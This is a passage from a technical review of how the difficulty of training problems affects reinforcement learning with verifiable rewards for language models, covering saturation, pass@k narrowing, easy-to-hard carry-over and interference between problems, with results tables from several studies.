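The best evidence for saturation comes from *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025), because they measured how often training produced any signal. They estimated each problem's pass rate with the starting model, then trained copies of that model on the easiest tenth of the problems, the hardest tenth, a tenth from the middle, or a random tenth. Each copy was trained with the same number of problems, rollouts and updates.

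Each update used one problem, so the share of updates with a mixed group is also the share that taught the model anything. Pikus and colleagues call this the learnable percentage. The table gives the gain in accuracy on GSM8K in percentage points, with the learnable percentage in brackets:

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 (3.7%) | 26.7 (24.5%) | 34.2 (34.1%) |
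| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 (7.8%) | 24.3 (18.9%) | 39.4 (29.5%) |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 (6.6%) | 28.5 (23.3%) | 37.3 (40.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 (20.9%) | 39.4 (42.0%) | 40.3 (55.2%) |

Of a thousand updates on the easy set, Qwen3-4B learned from only 37, compared with 341 on the hard set. Across the models and tasks tested, the percentage of updates a model could learn from accounted for 66% of the variation in gains.

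Per useful update, the gains from the easy sets were about as large as those from the hard sets, or larger. A hundred useful updates raised Qwen3-4B's score by about 9 points with the easy set and 10 with the hard set. The gains were about 23 and 9 points for Phi-4, and about 17 and 7 for Llama. This comparison favors the easy sets, since the first updates usually bring the largest gains. Still, it doesn't suggest that what a model learns from easy problems is worthless, and the easy sets mostly failed because they contained so little for the models to learn.

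Those sets were also extreme. With five attempts per GSM8K problem, the easiest tenth probably consisted of problems the model had solved every time, so most were saturated before training began. The easy problems in Sancaktar and colleagues' experiment had a student pass rate of at most 0.91, and their model kept learning from them for some time. Llama-3.1-8B scored much lower before training, so it could still learn from even its easiest problems, and the choice of difficulty made little difference.

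Part of the large gains may have little to do with mathematics. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points on GSM8K, so it started at no more than 60.6%. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an older and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, started at 83.0%. The larger model's low starting score was probably due to something other than ability, perhaps the answer format or a length limit. Problems that it failed for that reason would be in the hard set, and training on them would quickly fix the fault. Training on the easiest tenth would not, because the verifier already accepted the model's answers to those problems.

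A second task, tracking seven objects as people swap them, had the same overall pattern, and training on hard problems did best for all three models tested. But the training pool had only 125 problems, so a tenth of it was about 12, and Phi-4 gained 29 to 33 points with all four choices.

Training on easy problems did not leave any model below its starting score in these experiments. The only test on harder problems was the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, where Qwen3-4B had eight attempts at each of 15 questions. It solved five before training, five after easy training, four after medium training and six after hard training. Pikus and colleagues interpret the result after hard training as better generalization, but a difference of one question is far too small to support that.

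*SwS* tested a milder contrast by adding generated problems of three difficulties to the training data for Qwen2.5-7B. The model had solved the simple problems in five to seven of eight attempts, the medium ones in three to five, and the hard ones in one to four. Compared with the simple problems, the medium and hard ones led to slower progress on the training set but longer-lasting gains on the evaluation set, and the gains from the hard problems lasted longest. Every simple problem had at least one failed attempt to learn from at the start, so the result is consistent with the simple problems becoming saturated during training.

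### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

Nguyen and colleagues tested for narrowing by measuring pass@128. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on easy MATH problems, hard ones, or the full set, for 512 steps each, again judging difficulty by how often an already trained copy solved each problem. They later repeated the full and hard runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives pass@128 in percent:

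| Model and training set | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, starting model | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen, easy problems | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Qwen, full set | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Qwen, hard problems | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama, starting model | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
| Llama, full set | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama, hard problems | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |

Training on easy problems lowered Qwen's pass@128 on all three tests relative to the starting model, so the result counts as harm and not just wasted computing time. The losses are modest on two of the tests, and on MATH-500 the drop is about nine problems out of 500. Each setting was run only once, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single number.

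Training on the full set hurt performance about as much as training on the easy set, and slightly more on Minerva, so adding harder problems gave little protection. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that training tends to build on what the model already does well. Llama lost much more than Qwen when trained on the full set, but there was no easy-only run for Llama, so its results can't isolate the effect of easy problems.

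The definition of "hard" was unusually favorable to the hard set. Nguyen and colleagues had discarded every problem that the already trained copy never solved, so all the remaining problems were within reach of RLVR. A developer would not know which problems to discard before training, and an ordinary set of hard problems would include many that the model cannot learn.

They also ran a small experiment that controlled what the model had seen beforehand. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, with the most common digit appearing about 16 times as often as the rarest, so that common digits were easy and rare ones hard. They then trained it further with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. Pass@k fell when this second stage favored the common digits or used all digits equally. When it favored the rare ones, pass@k rose and then fell. A network trained with GRPO from the start showed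 no such decline. The pattern matches the language model results, although recognizing a rare digit is very different from solving a hard mathematics problem.

### Training only on hard problems

The main drawback of leaving out easy problems to avoid overfitting is slow learning. The hard-set run at Meta FAIR was slow, and Nguyen and colleagues found that Qwen's reward on its hard training problems barely rose, even with more training. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), problems that a strong model never solves at first can each take hundreds or even thousands of training steps before a breakthrough. An experiment that stops after a few hundred steps may therefore understate how much a model can eventually learn from hard problems.

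When Nguyen and colleagues extended hard-only training from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model gradually lost its ability to solve easier problems. Its average accuracy on MATH-500 and its overall pass@128 both fell, while its pass@128 kept rising on problems that the starting model had never solved. This trade-off is the reverse of overfitting to easy problems, and an overall score would show only the decline.

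*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the strongest evidence against hard-only training. It sorted problems by how many of eight attempts the model got right before training, and called a problem hard if all eight failed. For Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, medium problems gave the largest gains, easy ones gave smaller but steady gains, and hard ones helped least. Training on the easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set, which included the hard ones.

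"Hard" means something different here than in the paper by Pikus and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict these. Their hardest problems were grade-school questions, and 30% to 40% of the updates on them produced a mixed group. A competition problem that a small model fails eight times in a row is much more likely to be one it can't solve. A hard set can be the best or the worst choice depending on how often the model succeeds on it.

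Rare successes can also harm training. In another experiment, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained the model on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each difficulty level. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems also helped, but many sharply reduced accuracy, sometimes to below the starting model's. In one case, the model answered a geometry question with the number 40 and no reasoning, and the verifier accepted it because the number was right. If that answer is the only success in a group of eight, GRPO with division by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of +2.65, which strongly reinforces a lucky guess.

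Keeping some easy problems in the mix so that the model doesn't forget them can limit its progress on hard ones. When Qu and colleagues added 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones, pass@32 on the hard problems rose faster at first but leveled off lower than when they trained on the hard problems alone.

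## When practice on easy problems carries over to harder ones

Premise 3, that skills learned on easy problems do not carry over to harder ones, is too strong. In several controlled experiments, models trained only on short problems became much better at longer ones. Other experiments with a similar design found almost no carry-over. What the easy problems have in common with the hard ones seems to matter more than the easy problems' pass rates, which don't explain the difference in results.

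### From short chains to long ones

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence against the premise in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. They trained small models on program-generated problems with few steps and tested them on problems of the same kind with more steps.

Two kinds were arithmetic word problems from a generator called MathGAP. In a chain problem, each amount depends on the one before. In a two-step example, Joshua has 15 meters of rope, receives 14 more, and then has 5 more than Alex, so Alex has 24. The models trained on chains of one to five steps and were tested on chains of up to 18. In a sum problem, the text gives everyone's amount and the model adds them up. The training problems had 2 to 10 amounts, and the test problems had up to 19.

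The table gives accuracy on chain problems before and after GRPO training on an even mix of the five training levels:

| Model | 5 steps (in training) | 10 steps | 11–18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 → 0.90 | 0.05 → 0.60 | 0.03 → 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 → 0.98 | 0.62 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.87 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.66 → 0.80 | 0.33 → 0.53 | 0.20 → 0.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.83 → 0.88 | 0.69 → 0.75 |

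On sums of 16 to 19 amounts, Llama-3.2-1B went from 0.00 to 0.53, Llama-3.2-3B from 0.10 to 0.87, and Qwen3-0.6B from 0.51 to 0.59.

Much of the gain on long chains is what we would expect if training only made each step more reliable. If steps succeed or fail independently, accuracy on ten steps should be the square of accuracy on five. For the four trained models, the predicted accuracies are 0.81, 0.96, 0.64 and 0.96. The actual accuracies were lower, at 0.60, 0.94, 0.53 and 0.88, so long chains also cause some errors that per-step reliability doesn't explain.

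"Easy" here means short, but short problems were not always easy for the models. Before training, Llama-3.2-1B solved only 39% of five-step chains and 4% of ten-amount sums, so its training set included many problems that were hard by pass rate. Qwen3-1.7B comes closest to practicing on easy problems, since it solved at least 97% at each of the five training levels before training. It gained only six points on the longest chains, probably because it made so few mistakes that training had little to correct.

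Some of Llama-3.2-1B's improvement may also come from learning to present its answers properly, which the reward encouraged and the model often failed to do at first. Llama-3.2-3B didn't have this problem, and its accuracy on the longest chains still nearly doubled.

The third kind of problem was the knights-and-knaves puzzle, with three to six characters in training and seven to ten in the tests. Training helped less on these puzzles. To judge one character's statement, a solver often has to assume something about the others and backtrack if the assumption fails, so solving a larger puzzle takes more than repeating the same steps more times.

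These results show that training on short chains can help a model solve much longer ones. None of the models trained on long chains, so the results don't show whether doing so would have helped more.

### Changing the mix and the order

Mordig and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the order of the levels matters. They compared an even mix with four schedules, using the same number of updates for each. Two schedules went through the levels one at a time, either upwards or downwards. The other two started at one end of the range and gradually added the remaining levels. No schedule consistently beat the even mix on the harder test problems, and the differences between schedules were negligible compared with the effect of training itself.

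Comparing two of these schedules comes close to a direct test of the argument about easy problems, because their difficulty mixes differ. For chain problems, the schedule that started with one step and added longer chains drew about 66% of its problems from the two easiest levels, while the one that started with five steps and added shorter chains drew about 18%. The schedule with more easy problems was not consistently worse.

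The difference in training signal was smaller than those percentages suggest. All four models in the table solved at least 95% of one-step problems before training, so most groups of rollouts on those problems gave no signal. The tests could also miss a small effect, because with 128 test problems per level, an accuracy of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04.

The last third of training in the downward schedule was on one-step problems, and performance on long chains again did not drop consistently. This is some evidence that training on easy problems doesn't erase what a model has learned from harder ones, although a model that solves all the easy problems will hardly change when trained on them.

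### Single steps and combinations of steps

Even the easy problems in the MathGAP training sets mostly required several operations in a row. The results are very different when the easy problems require only one operation.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first used supervised training to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. During reinforcement learning, the model saw only the names and had to predict the output. Some problems applied a single function, and others applied one function to the result of another. The tests used functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning problems.

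After training on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems. If it could apply one function after another, it should have solved about 81% of two-function problems and 73% of three-function problems. It solved fewer than 25% of the two-function problems and almost none of the three-function problems, so it had not learned to combine the functions it could apply individually.

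Training on two-function problems raised accuracy on new two-function problems to 64%. Accuracy also rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to about 15% on four-function problems, although the model had never practiced problems that long. An even mix of one- and two-function problems worked well too, so the single-function problems did no obvious harm when the model practiced combinations as well.

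The training method also affected how well practice carried over. When Yuan and colleagues had the model imitate its own correct solutions to the same two-function problems, its accuracy reached only 15% on two functions and never exceeded 2.6% on three. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar contrast for a small model that rewrites strings of symbols. Reinforcement learning let the model solve new problems that it had rarely solved before, even when it had been given many more attempts, while imitation improved results early and then stalled.

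The ability to combine steps can even carry over between tasks. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target number. One model could already perform the basic Countdown operations but had never trained on problems that combined them. After it trained on combinations of string functions, it solved 35% of the Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty.

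He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same pattern with standard data structures. In a single-operation problem, the model might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], giving [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined problem, it might then delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps.

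Training on sequences also preserved or improved accuracy on single operations. The reverse was not true:

- When a sequence repeated one kind of operation, training on single operations helped only slightly.
- When insertions and deletions alternated, it gave little or no gain, and two other models had the same difficulty.
- When the problem split into branches whose results had to be merged, accuracy soon fell almost to zero as problems got longer.

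The last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the untrained model already solved nearly all of the single operations in the branching task. Training on them would have produced few mixed groups, so the model may have failed to improve because it learned almost nothing, rather than because what it learned didn't carry over.

He and colleagues give two reasons for the general pattern. First, errors accumulate, so a model that gets each operation right 95% of the time will get a sequence of 30 right only 21% of the time, compared with 74% if it gets each operation right 99% of the time. Second, the model has to continue from its own earlier results, which can differ from the tidy starting points in single-operation problems.

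*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar gap. Reinforcement learning on single operations raised accuracy from 4.8% to 14.8%, while training on sequences instead raised it to 42.6%.

Length and structure are easy to confuse in such tests. A model that can handle ten additions instead of five has not necessarily learned to combine additions with anything else. In *How does RL induce skill composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora try to separate the two by tracking success on Countdown by the structure of the solution as well as the number of inputs.

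### What the model can already do

Practice on single skills can still prepare a model for problems that combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two kinds of supervised training before reinforcement learning on composite problems. Reinforcement learning worked after training on about 18,000 examples of the separate skills, but a model that had started with the same number of composite examples struggled. The model that had trained on the separate skills then needed less than a tenth of the composite data to learn to combine them.

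A model that can solve each part of a problem may still need examples of combining the parts before reinforcement learning helps. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. Without those two-part chains, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part.

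The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without any such examples. The size of the first combinations may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues began with two functions, and their model already occasionally succeeded with three. A model that starts with three to five parts, each of which may take two steps, could fail every attempt and get no signal. If so, easy combinations give the model its first successes at combining, which neither single steps nor long chains can provide.

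Models with the same test score also differ in their starting skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews evidence that models improve more under reinforcement learning if they already check their work, backtrack and set subgoals. Two developers could therefore train on the same easy problems and see different amounts of carry-over.

### Linking easy problems to hard ones

The steps in a chain of additions can be counted, but most programming problems have no such measure. Sancaktar and colleagues therefore tried to generate problems that were connected across difficulty levels. Their teacher started from a hard problem and wrote progressively easier versions, and they checked the difficulty at each stage. This gave 1,012 chains, each with an easy, a medium and a hard problem.

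In the hard problem of one chain, the solver is given a map of points with directed connections and must find, for each point, the smallest angle that covers all its outgoing directions. In the medium version, the solver must find the smallest angle that covers a single list of compass bearings. In the easy version, the solver must find the angle between two bearings. All three require handling the jump from 359° to 0°.

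For comparison, they assembled 3,036 unlinked problems with the same distribution of student pass rates. They then trained Qwen3-8B Base on each set, using an abrupt shift from easy to hard problems, a gradual shift, or an even mix. Under both easy-to-hard schedules, the model solved more of the medium and hard training problems when the set also included easier versions of them. But the differences on benchmarks were marginal. The linked set had a modest advantage with the abrupt schedule and no consistent advantage with the gradual schedule or the even mix.

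Sancaktar and colleagues suspect that training on several levels at once makes the updates less effective. There are at least two other possible explanations. First, the model may have learned things specific to each chain, so that practice with two bearings helped with a list of bearings but not with a contest problem about something else. Second, the unlinked set covered about three times as many separate ideas, and that variety may have helped on benchmarks as much as the links did.

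The second is that some easy versions leave out what makes the hard problem hard. Another chain ends with computing the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turn one tree into another, which takes an elaborate algorithm. Its easy version asks only for the number of nodes in a tree. Judged by the student's pass rate, this is a good easy problem, but it gives practice only at reading the input format and uses none of the algorithm.

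### Training on one problem

Carry-over can occur even when a model trains on a single problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem each. Training on one geometry problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on 1,209 problems that included it. The average over six mathematics benchmarks, including AIME, rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. A question about wind pressure on a sail worked about as well, with a best score of 74.0% on MATH-500.

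Wang and colleagues describe both problems as relatively easy for the untrained model. The wind problem takes some simple algebra and then the cube root of 2,048, and the untrained model usually got as far as the cube root. But the reference answer was 12.8, and the correct value is about 12.7. In 128 attempts, 57.8% of the answers were 12.7 and only 6.3% were 12.8. The model understood the problem, but its pass rate against the reference answer was very low. The wind result is therefore weak evidence about training on problems with high pass rates.

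Most of the improvement from the geometry problem also had little to do with learning mathematics. According to the conference version of *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, only 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH-500 remain after accounting for better answer formatting. On the six-benchmark average, 7.0 of the 18.1 points gained remain.

Other runs support this. Wang and colleagues replaced the wind problem's reference answer with 929725, which the model never produced, so the model never earned a reward but still reached 64.4% on MATH-500. Without rewards, the main influence on the model was a term in the training objective that encourages varied output. Training with that term alone raised the score to 63.4%.

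More than formatting seems to carry over, and the benefit extends to other topics. Training on the geometry problem also improved results in algebra and number theory. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct benefited much less, gaining 1.5 points on average from the wind problem and 2.3 from the full set. Practice on one problem probably brings out habits that Qwen2.5-Math already had from earlier training. Those habits would help on hard problems as well as easy ones, but they are limited, so a developer could mistake a large early gain from easy problems for a skill that will keep growing.

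The model also kept improving after it had apparently mastered the wind problem. Training accuracy neared 100% within 100 steps, but average test accuracy rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. The number of rollouts helps explain this. Each step used 1,024 rollouts of the same problem, so at a pass rate of 99%, about ten of the 128 groups in a step would still contain a failure. In a generated set with thousands of nearly solved problems, each problem has far fewer chances to produce a useful failure.

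### How far apart the levels are

The idea that easy data might be enough for hard tasks predates most work on RLVR. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues compared training on easy and hard questions, using supervised fine-tuning and other methods. According to Kordi and colleagues' summary, models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard tests as models trained on hard data. The result mattered because correct answers to hard questions can be expensive to collect.

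Kordi and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in November 2025. They fine-tuned seven models, each time on one of ten difficulty levels, and tested them on the other nine. Gains shrank with distance from the training level, and on distant levels some models ended up less accurate than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions, but the benefit disappeared by about the middle of the range. Training on the hardest questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

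They think earlier work overestimated carry-over partly because it relied on human labels. If difficulty for humans is nearly unrelated to difficulty for models, "easy" and "hard" sets contain a similar mix of problems that are easy and hard for models, so training on either should give similar results. This objection applies to only some of the 2024 findings, because Hase and colleagues also used model-based measures of difficulty. Using two or three broad difficulty levels instead of ten narrow ones can also hide the drop in performance when training and test problems are far apart in difficulty.

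Supervised fine-tuning may make carry-over look worse than it would be in RLVR. Kordi and colleagues trained on small sets, from about 76 to 1,200 questions, and went through each five times. In experiments by Mordig and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions sometimes left accuracy on longer sums and larger puzzles lower than before training. Reinforcement learning generally raised accuracy, provided the model had some initial success. Under both methods, however, accuracy falls as problems get further from the training range. After GRPO, Llama-3.2-1B solved 87% of six-step chains, one step beyond its training range, but 27% of chains with 11 or more steps.

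### Short answers and old skills

Easy problems might be useful in training even if they teach a model nothing new about hard ones. For example, they might help keep answers short. Harder problems usually need longer solutions, so a model that practices only on them might start writing long answers to everything. Including easy problems would let short answers earn rewards too.

However, GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so an easy problem discourages long answers only if longer attempts at it fail more often. In the experiments by Mordig and colleagues, answer lengths were nearly the same whichever levels the schedule favored. This test was limited, because answers to the arithmetic problems were capped at 2,000 tokens and penalized for reaching the cap. The model's answers to the wind problem are a clearer warning. After about 1,300 steps they became much longer, and eventually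 they mixed correct calculations with meaningless text in several languages.

Preventing forgetting is a better-supported reason to keep easy problems. Kordi and colleagues found that training on the hardest questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, lowered accuracy on easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect after long training on hard mathematics problems. The risk of forgetting is smaller when hard problems contain the easy ones as parts. A model that practices sequences of insertions and deletions is still practicing insertion, which would explain why He and colleagues saw no loss on single operations.

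GRPO makes easy problems well suited to this job. A problem that the model always solves does not affect training, but if its pass rate drops to 0.8, it gives 64% of the maximum signal without any change to the training set. The rollouts still take computing time, but only a modest amount when the answers are short.

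## How easy problems can hold back harder ones in a mixed set

Premise 4 is that learning easy problems makes harder ones more difficult to learn. Several experiments on mixed training sets support it, but most show only that a model learns the hard problems more slowly or less reliably. Few test whether the model could still learn them later, so the evidence that easy problems delay learning is stronger than the evidence that they do lasting damage.

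Researchers have proposed three explanations. An update that helps with an easy problem might lower the model's chance of solving a hard one. Training on easy problems might reduce the variety in the model's attempts before it finds a way to solve the hard ones. Or training might change the model so little that it improves only on problems suited to its existing features.

### Ray interference

The first explanation is older than RLVR. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied why reinforcement learning often stalls on long plateaus and picks up one skill at a time, even when learning several at once would be faster. They traced this to a combination of two conditions. The skills share parameters, so an update for one can undo progress on another. The system also learns only from its own attempts, so it learns slowly whatever it does badly. (The name comes from a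 plot that looks a little like a ray fish.)

Their smallest example has two problems and two possible answers, A and B. A is right for the first problem and B for the second. Each problem has its own parameter, and a third parameter shifts both problems towards A or towards B. A success on the first problem moves the shared parameter towards A, which makes the second problem harder. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the pass rates, and $a=p_1(1-p_1)$ and $b=p_2(1-p_2)$ are the signal strengths, then for very small updates the pass rates change at the rates

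$$\dot p_1=a(2a-b),\qquad \dot p_2=b(2b-a).$$

The second pass rate falls whenever $a$ is more than twice $b$.

Suppose the first problem starts at 0.5 and the second at 0.05. Then $a$ is 0.25 and $b$ is 0.0475, so the harder problem gets worse. By the time the easier problem reaches 0.95, the harder one has dropped to about 0.02. The easier problem's signal is mostly gone by then, and the harder one starts to recover, but very slowly because the system rarely solves it. The harder problem takes roughly five times as long to reach 0.5 as it would alone. If both problems had started at 0.05, it would have taken only twice as long, so in this example pairing a hard problem with an easier one slows it more than pairing it with an equally hard one.

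The easiest partners hold back a narrower range of hard problems than partners of medium difficulty do. A partner with a pass rate of 0.5 pushes down any problem with a pass rate below about 0.15. A partner at 0.9 pushes down only those below about 0.05, and one at 0.97 only those below about 0.015. If language models behave like this example, the problems most likely to hold back hard ones are those that give the strongest signal, which developers usually consider ideal.

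In a version with eight problems, Schaul and colleagues found that the system typically learned about three and then learned the rest one at a time, with each plateau much longer than the last. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters. It also disappeared under supervised learning, where the system can learn from a correct answer it would almost never have produced.

The two problems in the example conflict by design because they need opposite answers. Two mathematics problems may share a method, in which case learning one helps with the other. The equations have only one stable end point, where the system solves both problems, so they predict a delay rather than a permanent loss. This prediction assumes that every success contributes to learning, however rare. With groups of eight rollouts, a problem with a 0.02 chance of success produces a success in only 15% of groups,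 and a developer may stop training long before performance recovers.

### Hard problems with and without easy ones

The best evidence from language models is in *POPE*, where Qu and colleagues chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They report an average pass rate of 0.57% on this hard set, so at least some of the problems were very hard but not impossible. Training on 256 of them mixed with 256 "easy" problems, which the model initially solved about 30% of the time, produced the faster start and lower plateau described earlier. When the easy problems were ones it initially solved about 60% of the time, the model ended up solving even fewer of the hard ones.

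The table gives results in percent. The hard problems are the ones the models trained on. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and HMMT is usually considered harder.

| Training set | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard only | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
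| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard, with hints, + 256 easy | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard, with hints, + 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Without hints, adding 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2%. The model still did better on the hard set than before training, so the easy problems only slowed its progress. They also raised its AIME score by 12 points and its HMMT score by 6. Qu and colleagues say this is because the easy set is similar in difficulty to the competitions. A developer who cares about new competition problems would choose the mixed set, but one who wants to extend the range of problems the model can solve might not.

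Dilution may explain part of the loss. If the runs had the same batch size and number of steps, adding 256 easy problems would have halved the number of attempts at the hard ones, and adding 1,000 would have cut it to about a fifth. Dilution should slow learning without stopping it, so the early plateau is better evidence of interference than the final scores are.

In a smaller experiment, Qu and colleagues paired a hard problem with each of two easy problems that the starting model solved about equally often. One easy problem was similar in content to the hard one, judging by numerical representations of the texts, and the other was as different as possible. With the unrelated easy problem, the model quickly mastered the easy problem but took much longer to solve the hard one than when it trained on the hard one alone. Since the two easy problems were equally difficult, the difference in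 results came from their content.

The results of pairing the hard problem with a related one are less clear. According to the main text, the pairing slightly speeds up learning of the hard problem, but according to a figure caption, it takes many more steps than training on the hard problem alone. The timing also depends on luck, because a model trained on the hard problem alone often earned no reward until it solved the problem by chance, after which it learned quickly. One hard problem is too few to establish how large the effect usually is.

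Training with hints tests the explanation more directly. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues looked for a short opening section of a human solution that let the model finish correctly at least once, and used it as the hint. They then trained on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted versions. With hints, adding 1,000 easy problems lowered pass@1 on the unhinted hard problems from 15.5% to only 14.0%.

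This result suggests that the easy problems did most of their harm while the model was getting no reward on the hard ones. Even in a mostly easy set, a model can learn from a hard problem that it sometimes solves. But the hints also reduced dilution, because they added a second version of each hard problem and so raised the hard share of the largest mix from about 20% to 34%.

### How an update reaches other problems

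Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for the effect of one problem on another. Suppose training updates the model on a solution $y$ to problem $x$, with advantage $A$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of a solution $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,A\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x').$$

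The dot product is positive if the parameter changes that make one solution more likely also make the other more likely. Reinforcing a correct solution to the first problem then helps with the second. If the dot product is negative, reinforcing that solution hurts performance on the second problem.

Penalizing a wrong solution can also do harm. Suppose a substitution fails on one problem but is the right approach to another. The dot product between the two solutions may be positive. If it is, lowering the probability of the failed attempt also lowers that of the correct solution.

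Hard problems are especially exposed to this. If all of a hard problem's rollouts fail, it contributes nothing to the update, so any change in its pass rate comes from training on other problems.

Nguyen, La and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 mathematics problems. In the run they analyzed most closely, average pass@1 on four benchmarks rose throughout training, but pass@256 fell below the starting model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. As training went on, the model gave lower and lower probability to correct solutions that the starting model had written. Between pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in this probability went with larger drops in pass@128.

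The correlation is only moderate evidence that interference caused the loss. A model that settles on one way of solving a problem gives its old solutions less probability even if it now solves the problem every time. Both quantities also tend to fall as training goes on, so they could be correlated without one causing the other.

Qwen2.5-Math provides a more concrete example. Before training, the model sometimes reasoned by writing code and sometimes in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, and training gradually made the model use it almost everywhere. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, code had initially been more accurate, and performance fell. Learning what worked on most of the training problems thus interfered with performance on a different set, though the two sets differ in content as well as difficulty.

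### Leaving out what the model already solves

To reduce interference, Nguyen, La and colleagues proposed SELF, a method that trains only on problems the model gets wrong when it always picks its most likely next token. This excludes most easy problems but can keep ones that the model solves fairly often. SELF also adds a penalty for giving low probability to solutions the starting model would have written. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 on Minerva, in percent:

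| Model | Starting model | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8 / 70.7 | 24.0 / 65.1 | 23.1 / 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6 / 66.9 | 29.4 / 60.7 | 30.4 / 71.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3 / 49.3 | 15.8 / 50.7 | 17.0 / 57.4 |

SELF had about the same pass@1 as GRPO and a higher pass@256 for all three models. On MATH-500, its pass@1 was up to two points lower. These comparisons don't show how much leaving out easy problems helped, because SELF also changes the penalty, which directly protects old solutions. Training with each change separately would show how much each one contributes.

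GRPO did not always reduce the range of problems a model could solve. Llama's pass@256 on Minerva rose slightly, and the 7B Qwen model also improved on AIME 2024 when given many attempts.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tested for such losses on 1,060 new competition problems, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. The starting model overtook the trained one at somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts for two 1.5B models, but not for two 7B models. Even in the smaller models, training improved results on the average problem at nearly every level of difficulty. The loss came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, on which the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

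Problems with the same starting pass rate also had very different outcomes, with some improving several-fold and others collapsing. A simple rule that training improves easy problems at the expense of hard ones doesn't easily explain this. A low pass rate may make a problem more likely to get worse, but something else determines whether it does.

Gradient measurements have not explained why some hard problems seem unlearnable. Chen, He and Zhao suspected interference and compared gradients from correct and incorrect rollouts, both within a problem and across the training set. They found little interference and no clear difference between learnable and unlearnable problems.

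However, comparing gradients across the whole model can miss conflicts. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), a model trained on mathematics and question answering had nearly unrelated overall gradients for the two subjects. The gradients consistently conflicted in some components but agreed in others, and this cancelled out in the total. The same could happen between easy and hard problems, but this experiment compared subjects.

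### Losing variety before reaching the hard problems

The second explanation, which Sancaktar and colleagues had in mind, is that training on easy problems lowers policy entropy until the model is unlikely to try the unusual approach a hard problem needs.

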